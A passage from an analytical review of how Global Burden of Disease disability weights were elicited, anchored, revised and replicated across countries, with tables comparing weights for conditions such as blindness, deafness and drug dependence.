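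An explanation based on Nord's critique would cover most of the table. He argued that "health" has no clear meaning as a single dimension and that the question probably biases answers about conditions that people don't associate with being ill. The weights fell for blindness, deafness, infertility and a missing finger, which people can have without being ill in the everyday sense, and rose for epilepsy, back pain and addiction, which are closer to ordinary ideas of illness. The explanation fits well, but Nord wrote after the weights were published, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

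The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because it changed the respondents, the question, the descriptions and the definition of what was being measured all at once. If the team had also asked health professionals the new question, they could have separated the effect of the question from the effect of asking the public.

IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2010 (GBD 2010) Disability Weights* (2012) lists an uncertainty interval beside each of the 220 weights. This is an improvement on the earlier panel, which had published little about the spread of its answers. The interval for blindness runs from 0.132 to 0.272. A funder who read it as the range of defensible weights would have ruled out 0.60, the weight that the same project had used for more than a decade.

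### The claim of common values

Salomon and colleagues thought their most important finding was that people in very different places gave similar answers. They ran the probit model separately for each survey and compared the scores for the 108 health states the surveys shared with those from the pooled data. The correlation was 0.9 or more in every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They took this as strong evidence against the popular view that judgements of disability must vary widely between cultures.

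Each survey was part of the pool it was compared with, which raises the correlations a little. Comparing two surveys directly avoids this. Scores from the web respondents, who had the most education, and the Tanzanians, who had the least, had a correlation of 0.89. The Bangladeshi answers were the noisiest, and noise lowers a correlation even when people's underlying views are the same.

Nord nevertheless called the international agreement "clearly overstated" and expected that countries which examined the method would have to adjust the weights considerably. This caution is reasonable because, as with the panels of the 1990s, a high correlation over such a wide range of severity can hide large differences. A rough calculation from the spread of the published weights suggests that, at a correlation of 0.9, about a third of the mild states could have a local weight more than twice or less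 than half the pooled one. At 0.75, the factor would be about three. Sampling error would explain some of these gaps, but a ministry that wants a weight for one disease can't tell which ones. Salomon and colleagues themselves warn that the broad pattern could mask real differences between countries on particular conditions. The comparison also covers only the scores before anchoring, so it can't show whether countries agree on how close the worst states are to death.

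The short descriptions may also have produced some of the agreement. Üstün and colleagues, whose 14-country study had found much weaker agreement, gave people the names of conditions. A name brings to mind what the condition means locally, including stigma and the chance of getting treatment, most of which a description of symptoms and functioning leaves out. Salomon and colleagues concede that brevity could have exaggerated the agreement, but add that it could also have reduced it if people in different places filled the gaps with different assumptions. They suggest that the earlier study's small, hand-picked groups of informants may have magnified the differences between countries.

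The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. People in very different societies seem to agree fairly well on which of two described sets of symptoms is worse. They may still disagree about how bad it is to have a particular disease where they live, because the disease causes different problems in different places. The GBD surveys provide good evidence that people agree about symptoms, but little evidence on whether they agree about living with a particular disease.

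### The 2013 update

In the autumn of 2013, researchers gave the web survey to 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. These respondents came from standing internet panels, whereas the earlier ones had found the survey themselves. The researchers set quotas for age, sex and education so that each sample resembled the country's population between 18 and 65.

The resulting GBD 2013 set has 235 states. For 135 of them, the European respondents judged the same descriptions used in 2010. Another 50 were not in the European survey, and their weights changed only slightly after the model was rerun on the larger dataset. The remaining states are 20 new ones and 30 with revised descriptions, and some of the revised descriptions produced very different weights from before.

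For the 185 health states whose descriptions stayed the same, the correlation between the 2010 and 2013 weights was 0.992, and four out of five weights changed by less than 20%. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the 2013 weights also use all the answers from 2010. Haagsma and colleagues checked the 2010 weights more independently by fitting the scores from the European answers alone to them. The fit was still good, explaining 80% of the variation across 172 states.

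The exceptions can matter to a funder. The weight for people with HIV who receive treatment rose from 0.053 to 0.078, so the same patients added almost 50% more to the burden of disability, although the description of their condition hadn't changed. The researchers had added many Europeans to the sample, who considered the condition worse. People interviewed face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania fell from 35% of the 2010 sample to 17% of the enlarged one. The 2013 paper acknowledges that most of the evidence came from high-income settings.

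The new surveys also tested whether a condition's duration affects how people judge its severity. Some respondents compared two people who would each be ill for one week, and others compared two people who would each be ill for life. The scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.981, which supports pooling the answers. But both people in a pair were always ill for the same length of time, so the test can't show whether the harm of an illness grows in proportion to its duration, as the DALY formula assumes.

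#### The anchor fails in Europe

About 30% of the European respondents also received population health equivalence questions, which asked them to choose between two health programmes. The second programme spared people a non-fatal illness. Increasing the number of people spared from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made that programme much more attractive, at least for moderately severe conditions. On average, the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among people with little education, 16 points among those in the middle and 19 points among the most educated. The answers also varied surprisingly little between mild and severe conditions.

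Haagsma and colleagues concluded that many people had probably answered at random and that this form of the question may not suit a web survey of the general population. Some respondents may instead have refused on principle to weigh deaths against illness, which would also make their answers insensitive to the numbers. Either way, the answers couldn't serve as an anchor.

The 2013 team therefore went back to the equivalence answers from the 2010 web survey. Respondents to that survey had distinguished better between numbers and between conditions, which Haagsma and colleagues attributed to their education and interest in the subject. One of the two European papers classes 25% of the European respondents as highly educated and the other 60%, presumably because they define the term differently. Both figures are far below the web survey's 93%.

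The 2010 respondents gave better answers, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't make them representative. People who understand a question about deaths and illness may also have different values from people who don't. The researchers chose coherent answers from volunteers interested in global health over a representative sample's answers, which looked close to random. They acknowledged that future studies might need a new way to anchor the weights.

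Haagsma and colleagues considered two alternatives, the time trade-off and the standard gamble, hard to use with the general public on the web. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many healthy years they would accept in place of a longer life with a condition. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The researchers also raised the possibility of letting health professionals recalibrate the weights afterwards, which would return to experts a decision that the 2010 surveys had moved to the public.

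Most of the uncertainty in these weights probably comes from the equivalence answers used to anchor them. The 2010 weight for a moderate episode of depression was 0.406, with an interval of 0.276 to 0.551. In 2013, with twice as many respondents to the paired comparisons but the same equivalence answers, it was 0.396, with an interval of 0.267 to 0.531. The interval narrowed by only 4%, whereas it should have narrowed by about 30% if most of the sampling error came from the paired comparisons. When Haagsma and colleagues skipped the equivalence answers and fitted the European scores to the published 2010 weights, their interval for the same state was only about a third as wide. More surveys that ask who is healthier will therefore do little to make the weights more precise.

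### Weights in current use

The GBD still calculates years lived with disability from weights of this kind. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the main paper of the 2023 edition, states that its methods closely followed those of the 2021 edition. Its summary of changes lists tens of thousands of new data sources, five new causes of ill health and a new model of disease prevalence, but no new survey of how people value health states. The current weights therefore most likely still come from answers people gave between 2009 and 2013, in nine countries and on one open website.

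In 2015, the GBD 2013 team wrote that more data collection in other settings was planned or under way, and that the GBD would incorporate new evidence on weights as it appeared. The newer surveys that use the method have been national or local. *Eliciting national and subnational sets of disability weights in mainland China* (2022) reports a 2020–2021 survey of health workers in 31 provinces, which covered 206 health states and included the equivalence question. For *Online Pairwise Comparisons Survey on Disability Weight for Chronic Cadmium Poisoning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues used paired comparisons in the Chinese city of Shenyang in the summer of 2022, because calculating the burden of the disease required a weight for it.

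## Experiments that changed the wording of health states

In the 2010 surveys, people judged complete deafness from a description of somebody who "cannot hear at all, even loud sounds". They had to work out the consequences for themselves, and the resulting weight was 0.033, about the same as for a mild anxiety disorder. Later surveys showed that adding one or two consequences to such a description can change a weight far more than asking a different population.

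### Thirty revised descriptions

For the GBD 2013 set, the researchers revised 30 descriptions. Separate groups of specialists had helped to write the originals, so the amount of detail varied by condition. Eleven of the revisions, to intellectual disability and amputations, were meant to make related states consistent. Others added details the originals had left out, such as incontinence in spinal cord injury, and trouble communicating and relating to other people in severe hearing loss.

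| Health state | 2010 weight | 2013 weight | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | Social difficulties added |
| Severe hearing loss | 0.032 | 0.158 | Social difficulties added |
| Moderate hearing loss | 0.023 | 0.027 | Consistency only |
| Treated paraplegia | 0.047 | 0.296 | Incontinence added |
| Untreated paraplegia | 0.440 | 0.623 | Incontinence added |
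| Treated quadriplegia | 0.369 | 0.589 | Incontinence added |
| Profound intellectual disability | 0.157 | 0.200 | Consistency only |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 | None |

In 2010, the disability weight for complete deafness was about a sixth of the weight for blindness. Three years later, it was slightly higher than the weight for blindness. Specialists in vision loss had complained that the description of blindness was inadequate too, but the researchers did not revise it.

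The later weight set also adds the European respondents, so the figures in the table, which come from the two published sets, mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the new respondents. The European surveys allowed a test of the wording alone, because they included the old and new versions of all 30 descriptions and assigned them to people at random, though they never put both versions of a state in the same pair.

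Even so, the new respondents can explain only a small part of the largest increases. The same Europeans judged moderate hearing loss, whose description gained no mention of social difficulties, and its weight rose by just 0.004. Among all the states they judged whose descriptions had not changed, nearly three quarters of the weights changed by less than 20%. These changes understate how much the Europeans differed from earlier respondents, because the new weights for these states average both groups' answers, whereas only Europeans saw the revised descriptions. But doubling the changes to allow for this would still leave most of them below 40%, while the weight for complete hearing loss rose by about 550%, far beyond its published interval. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* concludes that wording matters more than differences between countries.

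The effect of an added symptom depends on what else the description contains. Adding incontinence raised the weight for treated paraplegia by 0.249, from 0.047 to 0.296, but raised the weight for untreated paraplegia by only 0.183, so the benefit of treating one person fell from 0.39 to 0.33 DALYs a year. Urinary incontinence alone has a weight of 0.139. If respondents had combined the two problems by the GBD's multiplication rule, the new weight for treated paraplegia would have been 1 − (1 − 0.047) × (1 − 0.139) = 0.18, well below 0.296. Perhaps the new description suggested more than urinary incontinence. The old one may also have been so brief that people pictured an otherwise healthy person who used a wheelchair.

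Revisions made only for consistency usually had smaller effects. The weights for the four levels of intellectual disability rose by 25% to 39%. The researchers call these shifts minor, but they increase the burden as much as if at least a quarter more people were affected. In 2010, losing both arms had a weight of 0.044 with treatment, while losing one arm had a weight of 0.13, as if losing one arm were worse. The 2013 weights removed this absurdity. With treatment, losing both arms had a weight of 0.123 and losing one arm had a weight of 0.039.

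Adding a consequence to the description of deafness raises the weight of deafness relative to every other condition, even when the consequence is real, and every condition has more consequences than fit into a short lay description. Specialists know their own conditions best, but they may also want those conditions taken seriously, so they are poorly placed to decide how much detail each one deserves. The researchers would prefer to base the descriptions on data from representative samples of people living with each condition, which they call a "vast and ambitious" undertaking. Such data still would not settle which consequences belong in a measure of health, since how isolated a deaf person is depends partly on how many people around her can sign.

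### A week or a lifetime

The survey results were almost the same whether respondents were told that both conditions in a pair would last a week or a lifetime. Across the 108 states that appeared in both versions, the results had a correlation of 0.981 (interval 0.973 to 0.987).

Three states fitted less well. Respondents judged speech problems and rectovaginal fistula (an abnormal opening between the rectum and the vagina) less severe in the lifetime version than their answers about a single week would predict, and untreated AIDS more severe. They may have assumed that people get used to speech problems and that untreated AIDS gets worse.

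This result is compatible with the large effects of the revised descriptions. A time frame applies to both people in a pair, so much of its effect cancels out, while a mention of incontinence applies to only one.

### Coffee, medication and illegal drugs

Joshua Salomon, who led the GBD surveys, tested whether the name of a cause affects a weight when the symptoms stay the same. He started with the description of caffeine addiction. The person drinks several cups of coffee a day to increase energy and stay alert, and feels tired and irritable and sometimes gets headaches when the effects wear off. The other versions changed only what the person takes. Salomon presented the results at a conference in Seattle in June 2013, and Mathers and Stevens reproduce them:

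| What the person takes several times a day | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.018 |
| Medication | 0.064 |
| An addictive substance | 0.067 |
| An addictive drug | 0.136 |
| An illegal, addictive drug | 0.198 |

The last weight is 11 times the first. Replacing "substance" with "drug" doubled the weight, and adding "illegal" raised it by almost 50%. Mathers and Stevens give no sample size or uncertainty intervals, so the tiny difference between the weights for medication and an addictive substance may be noise.

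Moral disapproval may not explain all of this. "Medication" suggests that the person has an illness to treat, which could be why it received more than three times the weight of coffee. People may also have assumed that an illegal drug is stronger than a legal one, or does damage that the description omits. But breaking the law does not make headaches worse, so at least part of the final increase probably reflects a judgement about the person.

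The 2010 weights for drug dependence were much higher than the old ones. Heroin dependence had a weight of 0.641, above the 0.51 for the terminal phase of cancer. WHO therefore used weights from an experiment with "masked" descriptions, which replaced the drug with a medicine. Instead of using heroin daily and having difficulty controlling the habit, the person in the masked description takes daily medication and has difficulty going without it. The withdrawal symptoms and the problems with daily activities are the same in both descriptions.

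| Dependence | Weight before 2010 | Drug named | Drug masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and other opioids | 0.363 | 0.641 | 0.34 |
| Cocaine | 0.237 | 0.376 | 0.26 |
| Amphetamines | 0.297 | 0.353 | 0.24 |
| Cannabis | 0.237 | 0.329 | 0.19 |

WHO adopted the masked weights, but the GBD kept the names, partly because experts argued that they indicate how severe the loss of health is. Someone who reads "heroin" may think of overdoses and infections, which are real harms that the short description omits. Mathers and Stevens accept that the names may carry such information. But they reply that the caffeine experiment shows the names also carry something unrelated to health, and that nobody can separate the two without better descriptions.

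The masked descriptions also bias the comparison, because replacing "difficulty controlling the habit" removes the loss of control that is central to addiction. People with diabetes have difficulty going without insulin, but they aren't addicted to it. The masked weight for heroin may therefore be too low, for the same reason that the original weight for deafness was. A better experiment would keep the loss of control in every version and change only the name of the drug. In the GBD 2013 set, which still named the drugs, the weight for moderate to severe heroin dependence rose to 0.697, about twice WHO's figure.

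### WHO's separate weights

WHO also thought that many of the 2010 weights were too low. Severe intellectual disability, for example, had a weight of 0.126, lower than the 0.142 for urinary incontinence. Nord had suggested that people who are asked about health give too little weight to disabilities that don't make people ill. Mathers and Stevens looked for a way to test this.

They needed a measure of severity that did not depend on whether a condition sounds like an illness, so they chose an extended version of the EQ-5D, a standard way of describing health. The extended version describes mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression, and cognition, each at one of three levels from no problems to severe ones. Dutch researchers had already described many conditions this way for their 1997 weights, and WHO's team wrote profiles for the other GBD states from the lay descriptions.

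The team then ran a regression on the 220 weights:

ln(1 − W) = a + (one term for each problem in the profile) + c × N

N is 1 for the 32 states that the team classed as potentially "non-health", such as blindness, deafness, infertility, intellectual disability and treated amputations, and 0 for the other 188. The logarithm makes the effects of different problems multiply. If moderate pain leaves 90% of a person's health and some trouble walking leaves 80% (invented figures), somebody with both keeps 72%, so the weight is 0.28. A positive c means the 32 states have lower weights than other states with the same problems.

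The estimate of c was large, positive and highly significant. When the team ran the same regression on older weights for 152 states, c was small and not significantly different from zero. They then fitted the equation to only the 188 ordinary states and used it to predict weights for the other 32.

WHO adopted the predictions for vision loss, most hearing loss, intellectual disability and infertility. The weight for blindness rose from 0.195 to 0.338, for profound intellectual disability from 0.157 to 0.444, and for primary infertility from 0.011 to 0.056. WHO also raised the weights for dementia, to keep them in proportion to those for intellectual disability. Its list of revised conditions does not include speech problems, although the equation predicted a weight of 0.221 for them, compared with 0.054 in the GBD.

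The replacements raised the burden of vision loss from 16.0 million to 31.4 million YLD, and that of hearing loss from 14.4 million to 25.6 million, based on WHO's prevalence figures for 2011.

### Whether WHO corrected an error

WHO's main argument is consistency. If difficulty with daily activities reduces health by a certain amount when back pain causes it, it should reduce health by the same amount when blindness does. WHO based its predictions on the public's answers about the 188 other states rather than restoring the old expert weights. For the more severe conditions, the predictions are on average about half the old weights, except for deafness, where the two are close.

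The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The team chose the 32 states after the weights were published, and many were conditions whose low weights critics had already attacked, so finding a gap was likely. Not all of the 32 had low weights, since severe disfigurement's weight of 0.398 was above the predicted 0.326. The absence of a gap in the older weights suggests that the earlier experts judged conditions by how they limit people, but it doesn't show that they were right to. Some of the older weights came from the Dutch study that had used the same six dimensions, which may have improved the fit.

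The team also changed some of the Dutch profiles after seeking expert advice or consulting other research. They added anxiety and depression to the descriptions of more severe intellectual disability, and cognitive effects to the description of severe hearing loss. Respondents can't have undervalued these problems if the description they read didn't mention them. The GBD also counts depression as a separate condition, so including it in the weight for intellectual disability risks counting some of it twice.

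The GBD 2013 weights provide a useful check. WHO published its predictions in November 2013, about two years before the new survey weights appeared:

| Health state | Weight before 2010 | GBD 2010 | WHO's prediction | GBD 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hearing loss | 0.333 | 0.032 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.281 | 0.215 |
| Treated paraplegia | 0.570 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.296 |
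| Severe intellectual disability | 0.820 | 0.126 | 0.383 | 0.160 |
| Profound intellectual disability | 0.760 | 0.157 | 0.444 | 0.200 |
| Blindness | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0.338 | 0.187 |

For hearing loss, WHO seems to have corrected an error. Once the description mentioned social difficulties, the public's answers produced weights fairly close to WHO's predictions. Some of this agreement may be luck, because WHO had added cognitive effects to its profiles, while the surveys had added social ones. But both additions suggest that the original description left out much of what makes deafness bad. The same is true of treated paraplegia, for which WHO's prediction was too low.

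Intellectual disability is different because the description of its profound level leaves little doubt about how severely it limits someone's life. In the lay description that Mathers and Stevens give, the person cannot understand basic requests and needs constant assistance with nearly everything. Respondents still gave it a low weight in 2010, and a revised description raised the weight to less than half of WHO's figure. This is most likely because many people don't regard somebody with an intellectual disability as unhealthy, however much help she needs. WHO's higher weight therefore restores part of an older judgement that a weight should reflect how much a condition limits a person, whether or not she is ill. That judgement may well be better for deciding where to spend money, but using it means overruling the public's answers to the question that the GBD asked.

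The weight for blindness stayed low in 2013, but its description still had little detail, so the specialists' complaint remains untested. Surveying people with a fuller description would help test it. If the weight rose towards 0.34, an omission from the description would explain the earlier low weight, as it did for deafness. If it stayed near 0.19, the disagreement would be about what counts as health.

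WHO continued to publish its own list of weights for some years. In the methods paper for its 2000–2015 estimates, WHO (2017) printed this list and the GBD's lay descriptions in separate annexes. WHO's *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024) states that its figures cannot be compared with those in earlier editions because the data and some methods have changed, but it does not state whether WHO still uses separate weights. If WHO and the GBD report different burdens for blindness, the difference may therefore come from the weights, even if the two agree on how many people are blind.

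## Replications across countries, patients and professionals

A new description of a health state can multiply its weight several times, so the fairest test of whether people in different places agree is to keep the descriptions fixed and change only the respondents. Since 2010, researchers in several countries have come close to this by running the GBD survey in their own populations. Most found that people put health states in roughly the same order as the GBD respondents, but the weights for particular conditions often differed by a factor of two or more.

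### Japan and the Netherlands

Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 members of a web panel in January 2019, with quotas for age, sex and prefecture. Each person judged 15 pairs drawn from 231 health states. The rank correlation between the Japanese weights and the GBD 2013 weights was 0.88. But 55 of the 226 states in both sets had weights that differed by more than a factor of two, and the Japanese weight was higher for 41 of those. The weights for 23 states differed by more than a factor of three.

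Japanese respondents gave higher weights than the GBD to injuries, blindness and deafness, and lower weights to mental disorders. Their weights were 0.080 for losing a toe (0.006 in the GBD), 0.427 for blindness (0.187) and 0.302 for moderate depression (0.396). Preventing one year of moderate depression is therefore worth about as much as preventing two years of blindness under the GBD weights, and about eight months of blindness under the Japanese weights.

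Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size, since the two uncertainty intervals for blindness do not overlap. Carelessness doesn't explain them either. When the survey repeated a pair, 78% of people made the same choice, slightly more than in the earlier surveys.

Translation probably explains some of the gaps. A moderate episode of infectious disease had a weight of 0.424 in Japan, compared with 0.242 for a severe episode, and Nomura and colleagues suspect that the Japanese wording blurred the difference. But a few mistranslations would not raise the weights for nearly every kind of amputation. The small group of Japanese informants in the 14-country ranking study of 1999 also ranked amputation and blindness relatively high, and depression and drug dependence low. They ranked conditions by name, so two quite different methods produced the same pattern twenty years apart.

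In a smaller and more recent replication, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) surveyed 3,994 people in June 2023 and compared the results with the European weights from 2013. Across 140 shared states, the rank correlation was 0.942, and the median weights (0.103 and 0.122) did not differ significantly. But 76 of the 140 Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. The medians were still similar because the differences largely cancelled out, with 43 of these weights above the intervals and 33 below. Long-term nerve injury had a weight of 0.280 in the Dutch survey, compared with 0.074 in the European weights, while a recent hip fracture had a weight of 0.099, compared with 0.228.

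That count of 76 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The European intervals were narrow because they left out most of the uncertainty about anchoring. Haagsma and colleagues found that 141 of their 172 European weights fell inside the wider GBD 2010 intervals. The Dutch team had also reworded some descriptions on the advice of disease experts. The weight for profound intellectual disability, one of the reworded states, was 0.076, lower than the weight for severe intellectual disability.

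The 2013 data also showed signs of a Dutch difference. The scores from Hungary, Italy and Sweden correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.94, but with the Dutch scores at only 0.86 to 0.89. This might reflect Dutch values, but the survey company had recruited Dutch respondents by emailing panel members individually, and respondents in the other three countries through a link on a website.

Neither replication tests the overall level of the weights. Nomura and colleagues asked people to choose between preventing deaths and preventing illness, but about half chose each programme regardless of the illness, so the team anchored the Japanese scores with answers from the 2010 web survey. Haagsma and Charalampous skipped the question and fitted their scores to the GBD 2013 weights. If the Japanese or Dutch population had considered all illness twice as bad relative to death, the published weights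 would have been almost the same.

### South Korea and the limits of correlation

In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, a South Korean team (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) anchored the weights without asking anyone to trade illness against death. They added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of health states, and respondents compared them with the others in the usual way. The model then fixed full health at 0 and being dead at 1. In 2014 the team interviewed 2,728 people face to face, filling quotas for region, sex, age and education, and surveyed another 3,188 on the web, recruited largely through medical colleges and hospitals.

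The Korean weights had a correlation of 0.80 with the GBD 2010 weights, but they are generally much higher. Of the 220 health states the two sets share, 28% have a weight below 0.4 in the Korean set, compared with 86% in the GBD set. Judging roughly from the published distributions, the average weight is 0.5 in the Korean set and 0.2 in the GBD set. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.123 in the Korean set and 0.005 in the GBD set, so preventing a year of it averts about 25 times as many DALYs under the Korean weights.

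As with the panels of the 1990s, a correlation can't reveal such a difference in level. The concordance correlation coefficient can, because it penalises differences in level as well as scatter:

concordance = 2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B) + (mean(A) − mean(B))²)

If A's weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and B's are twice as high, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is only 0.4. Concordance depends on absolute differences, so it barely changes when a weight rises from 0.005 to 0.010, even though this doubles the burden of a common mild condition. Nomura and colleagues also report the share of weights that differ by more than a factor of two, which captures large relative differences between small weights. For a budget, the most direct measure is to apply both sets of weights to the same prevalence figures and divide one total of years lived with disability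 by the other.

Ock and colleagues also calculated weights for the same health states in three other ways:

| Method | Correlation with GBD 2010 | Share of weights below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons including "being dead" | 0.796 | 28% |
| Paired comparisons anchored with population health equivalence questions | 0.802 | 99% |
| Rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0.681 | 22% |
| Standard gamble | 0.574 | 85% |

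Anyone choosing a method by its correlation with the GBD would pick the equivalence method, which has the highest correlation but produces the least usable weights. They all lie between 0.23 and 0.42, so untreated quadriplegia counts less than twice as much as a mild infection.

The team preferred the version with "being dead" because it spread the weights most evenly and kept the stages of each disease in order. Yet its weights for mild conditions are hard to believe. A state with no problems in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood had a weight of 0.116. Taken literally, that weight means a person with none of these problems loses more than a month of healthy life every year. Ock and colleagues point out that a Korean study of quality-of-life values had found a similar gap between "no problems" and full health, but people may simply have made similar errors in both surveys.

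The anchor also has a deeper problem. Nearly everyone agrees that a dead person is less healthy than a blind one, but we can't infer from this how many years of blindness people would accept to avoid losing a year of life. Haagsma and colleagues point out more generally in their 2014 review that unless a question involves a trade-off, the answers show which state people consider worse but not what they would give up to avoid it.

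The equivalence question failed in Japan, as it had in Europe, and gave implausibly similar weights in South Korea, so the public's answers have not yet provided a convincing anchor.

### A poor community in Cape Town

Most of these respondents lived in rich countries, but *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 677 adults in Lavender Hill, a Cape Town suburb where about a third of the homes were in informal settlements. Only 3% of respondents had studied beyond secondary school. The GBD team trained the South African researchers and lent them its software and health-state descriptions, and interviewers asked about 51 health states between September 2009 and March 2010.

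The correlation between the local weights and the GBD 2010 weights was only 0.44. Of the local weights, 59% were above the GBD intervals and 16% below, although the researchers had anchored them to the GBD weights. The local weight for ear pain was 0.486, compared with 0.018 in the GBD, and the local weight for an untreated forearm fracture was 0.488, compared with 0.050.

| Health state | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 | Japan | Netherlands | South Korea | Cape Town |
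|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 | 0.427 | 0.145 | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | 0.300 | 0.232 | 0.669 | 0.405 |
| Moderate depression | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.400 | 0.756 | 0.270 |
| Severe intellectual disability | 0.126 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 0.652 | 0.040 |
| One leg lost, untreated | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.233 | 0.219 | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Fingers lost (not the thumb) | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.274 | 0.252 |

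Neethling and colleagues suggest that their respondents valued mobility more than cognitive functioning, which would make sense where many people depend on physical work. An untreated leg amputation ranked third of the 51 states and severe intellectual disability last. However, quadriplegia ranked only thirtieth, with a weight of 0.306, which fits that explanation poorly. Blindness also had a lower weight than moderate loss of vision, and moderate dementia a lower weight than mild dementia. The interviews were in English, although some respondents spoke Afrikaans at home, and the survey did not repeat any pair to check whether people gave consistent answers.

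Each respondent also answered a single time trade-off question about how many of ten years with a condition they would give up to be healthy. Across the ten states covered, these answers tended to give the opposite order from the paired comparisons, so the researchers discarded them as an anchor. Quadriplegia came out worst at 0.700, and losing a leg came eighth at 0.052. The discarded answers agree much better with the GBD, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the GBD 2010 weights for the same ten states. Each state had only 54 to 83 respondents, so this agreement could partly be luck. Still, the same people seem to agree with the GBD weights under one method and disagree under another, which makes the survey weak evidence that poor communities have different values and better evidence that a method can fail where its designers expected it to work.

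The row for complete hearing loss shows that leaving a consequence out of a description, which lowered the weight in the wording experiments, need not lower it everywhere. The surveys in South Korea and Cape Town used the brief 2010 description, which doesn't mention isolation. Koreans still rated deafness far worse than mild anxiety (0.669 against 0.257), though the two were nearly equal in the GBD 2010 set, and people in Lavender Hill rated deafness worse than blindness. Respondents may have assumed the isolation or thought about losing work.

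### Professionals, the public and the choice of method

The panels of the 1990s agreed well with other panels of health professionals, but two small African studies suggest that they would have agreed less with the public. Neethling and colleagues describe a study in Zimbabwe in which local health professionals ranked the 22 Geneva conditions much as the Geneva panel had, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between those professionals and lay Zimbabweans was only about 0.3. The study had 68 respondents, so some of the gap may be noise, but some may also reflect the training that health professionals share and lay people lack.

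In Burkina Faso, Baltussen and colleagues asked 56 people, some of them health professionals, about nine health states. The professionals gave significantly lower weights than the public to five of them. They gave diabetes 0.34 and depression 0.66, compared with the public's 0.49 and 0.74. But they gave paraplegia a higher weight than the public did, 0.55 compared with 0.42, and the two groups almost agreed on blindness. Because the differences varied in size and direction, no single correction could reconcile the two groups' weights.

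Within a rich country, education seems to matter less. In the Dutch survey, the scores of people with low, middle and high levels of education all correlated at 0.95 or more. Respondents were answering an easy question about short descriptions, so background knowledge affected their answers less.

Two studies in the same country can differ more than studies in two countries that use the same method. Dutch experts gave blindness a weight of 0.43 in 1997, and the Dutch public gave it 0.145 in 2023. For a stroke with mild lasting impairments, the weight fell from 0.36 to 0.013. The later study changed the respondents, the descriptions and the valuation method all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the difference. Haagsma and Charalampous warn against using the two sets of weights in one calculation.

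A few comparisons in Haagsma and colleagues' review come closer to isolating the effect of one choice. The 1997 Dutch panel valued low back pain and prostate cancer differently even though the two had the same functional profile, so the name of the disease affected the weight. Rating scales also tend to produce higher weights than questions that require a sacrifice. In the Korean survey, which used both methods with a single sample, complete deafness had a weight of 0.701 on the rating scale and 0.398 in the standard gamble. Respondents give up nothing when they rate a condition, but many are reluctant to accept the risk of death in a gamble.

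The review also compared the rankings of 12 conditions in four weight sets. The GBD 2010 ranking correlated at 0.35 with the Geneva panel's and only 0.11 with the Dutch one. These figures probably understate the agreement, because the reviewers had to average each disease's stages into one weight. Published ranges can also mislead when they combine weights for different stages or severities. The review gives 0.147 to 0.83 as the range for severe depression, but the lower figure is an Estonian weight for depression of unstated severity, and the upper one is a Dutch weight for severe depression with psychotic features.

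### People who live with the condition

Hardly any of the people who set these weights were chosen because they had the condition being rated. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the general public does, according to several studies cited in a review by Haagsma and colleagues, the earliest from 1978. The review also cites researchers who dispute this, including Dolders and colleagues, whose 2006 meta-analysis found no significant difference between patients' preferences and the public's. Both findings could be right if patients rate some conditions as milder than the public does and others as worse, since the average difference across many conditions could then be near zero.

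The Dutch survey asked respondents about 11 kinds of chronic illness, and 46% had at least one. The scores from people with and without chronic disease had a correlation of 0.98, and Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that illness had no influence on the valuations. But the correlation would be just as high if people with a chronic disease thought every condition half as bad as others did. Respondents were also comparing random pairs of strangers and seldom judged the illness they had. Someone with arthritis may agree with everyone else that blindness is worse than a broken wrist and still think the public is wrong about arthritis.

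There are several explanations for why patients might give milder ratings, and each has different consequences for the weights.

Adapting to a disability really does improve people's lives. Someone who loses her sight learns to use a cane and a screen reader, and may take up work and hobbies that don't depend on vision. Her life is then better than it was in the first month, so a weight that treats every year of blindness like that month is too high. The improvement depends on which aids are available, so a weight based on well-equipped patients would be too low for people who have none.

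How people use a scale can change with their standards. After years of pain, a man may call his health "seven out of ten" because he now compares himself with other patients or with his worst days. If he would have called the same condition a four before he fell ill, the higher rating doesn't show that he feels better. Asking about particular experiences, such as how many hours he was in pain yesterday, is less open to this problem than asking for an overall rating.

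The public may also err in the other direction. People who imagine becoming paraplegic tend to think of the loss and what they could no longer do, and forget that most of an ordinary day would still consist of meals, conversation and television. The GBD descriptions encourage this because they list symptoms and limitations but not what the person can still enjoy. This mistake would make the public's weights too high even if nobody adapted.

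Selection can produce the same gap between patients' and the public's ratings even if no individual's ratings change. Patients who have died or are too ill to answer don't take part in surveys, so respondents have milder cases than the description suggests. A single survey comparing patients with the public can't separate these causes. Following the same people from before they fall ill would partly correct for selection and show how quickly their ratings recover.

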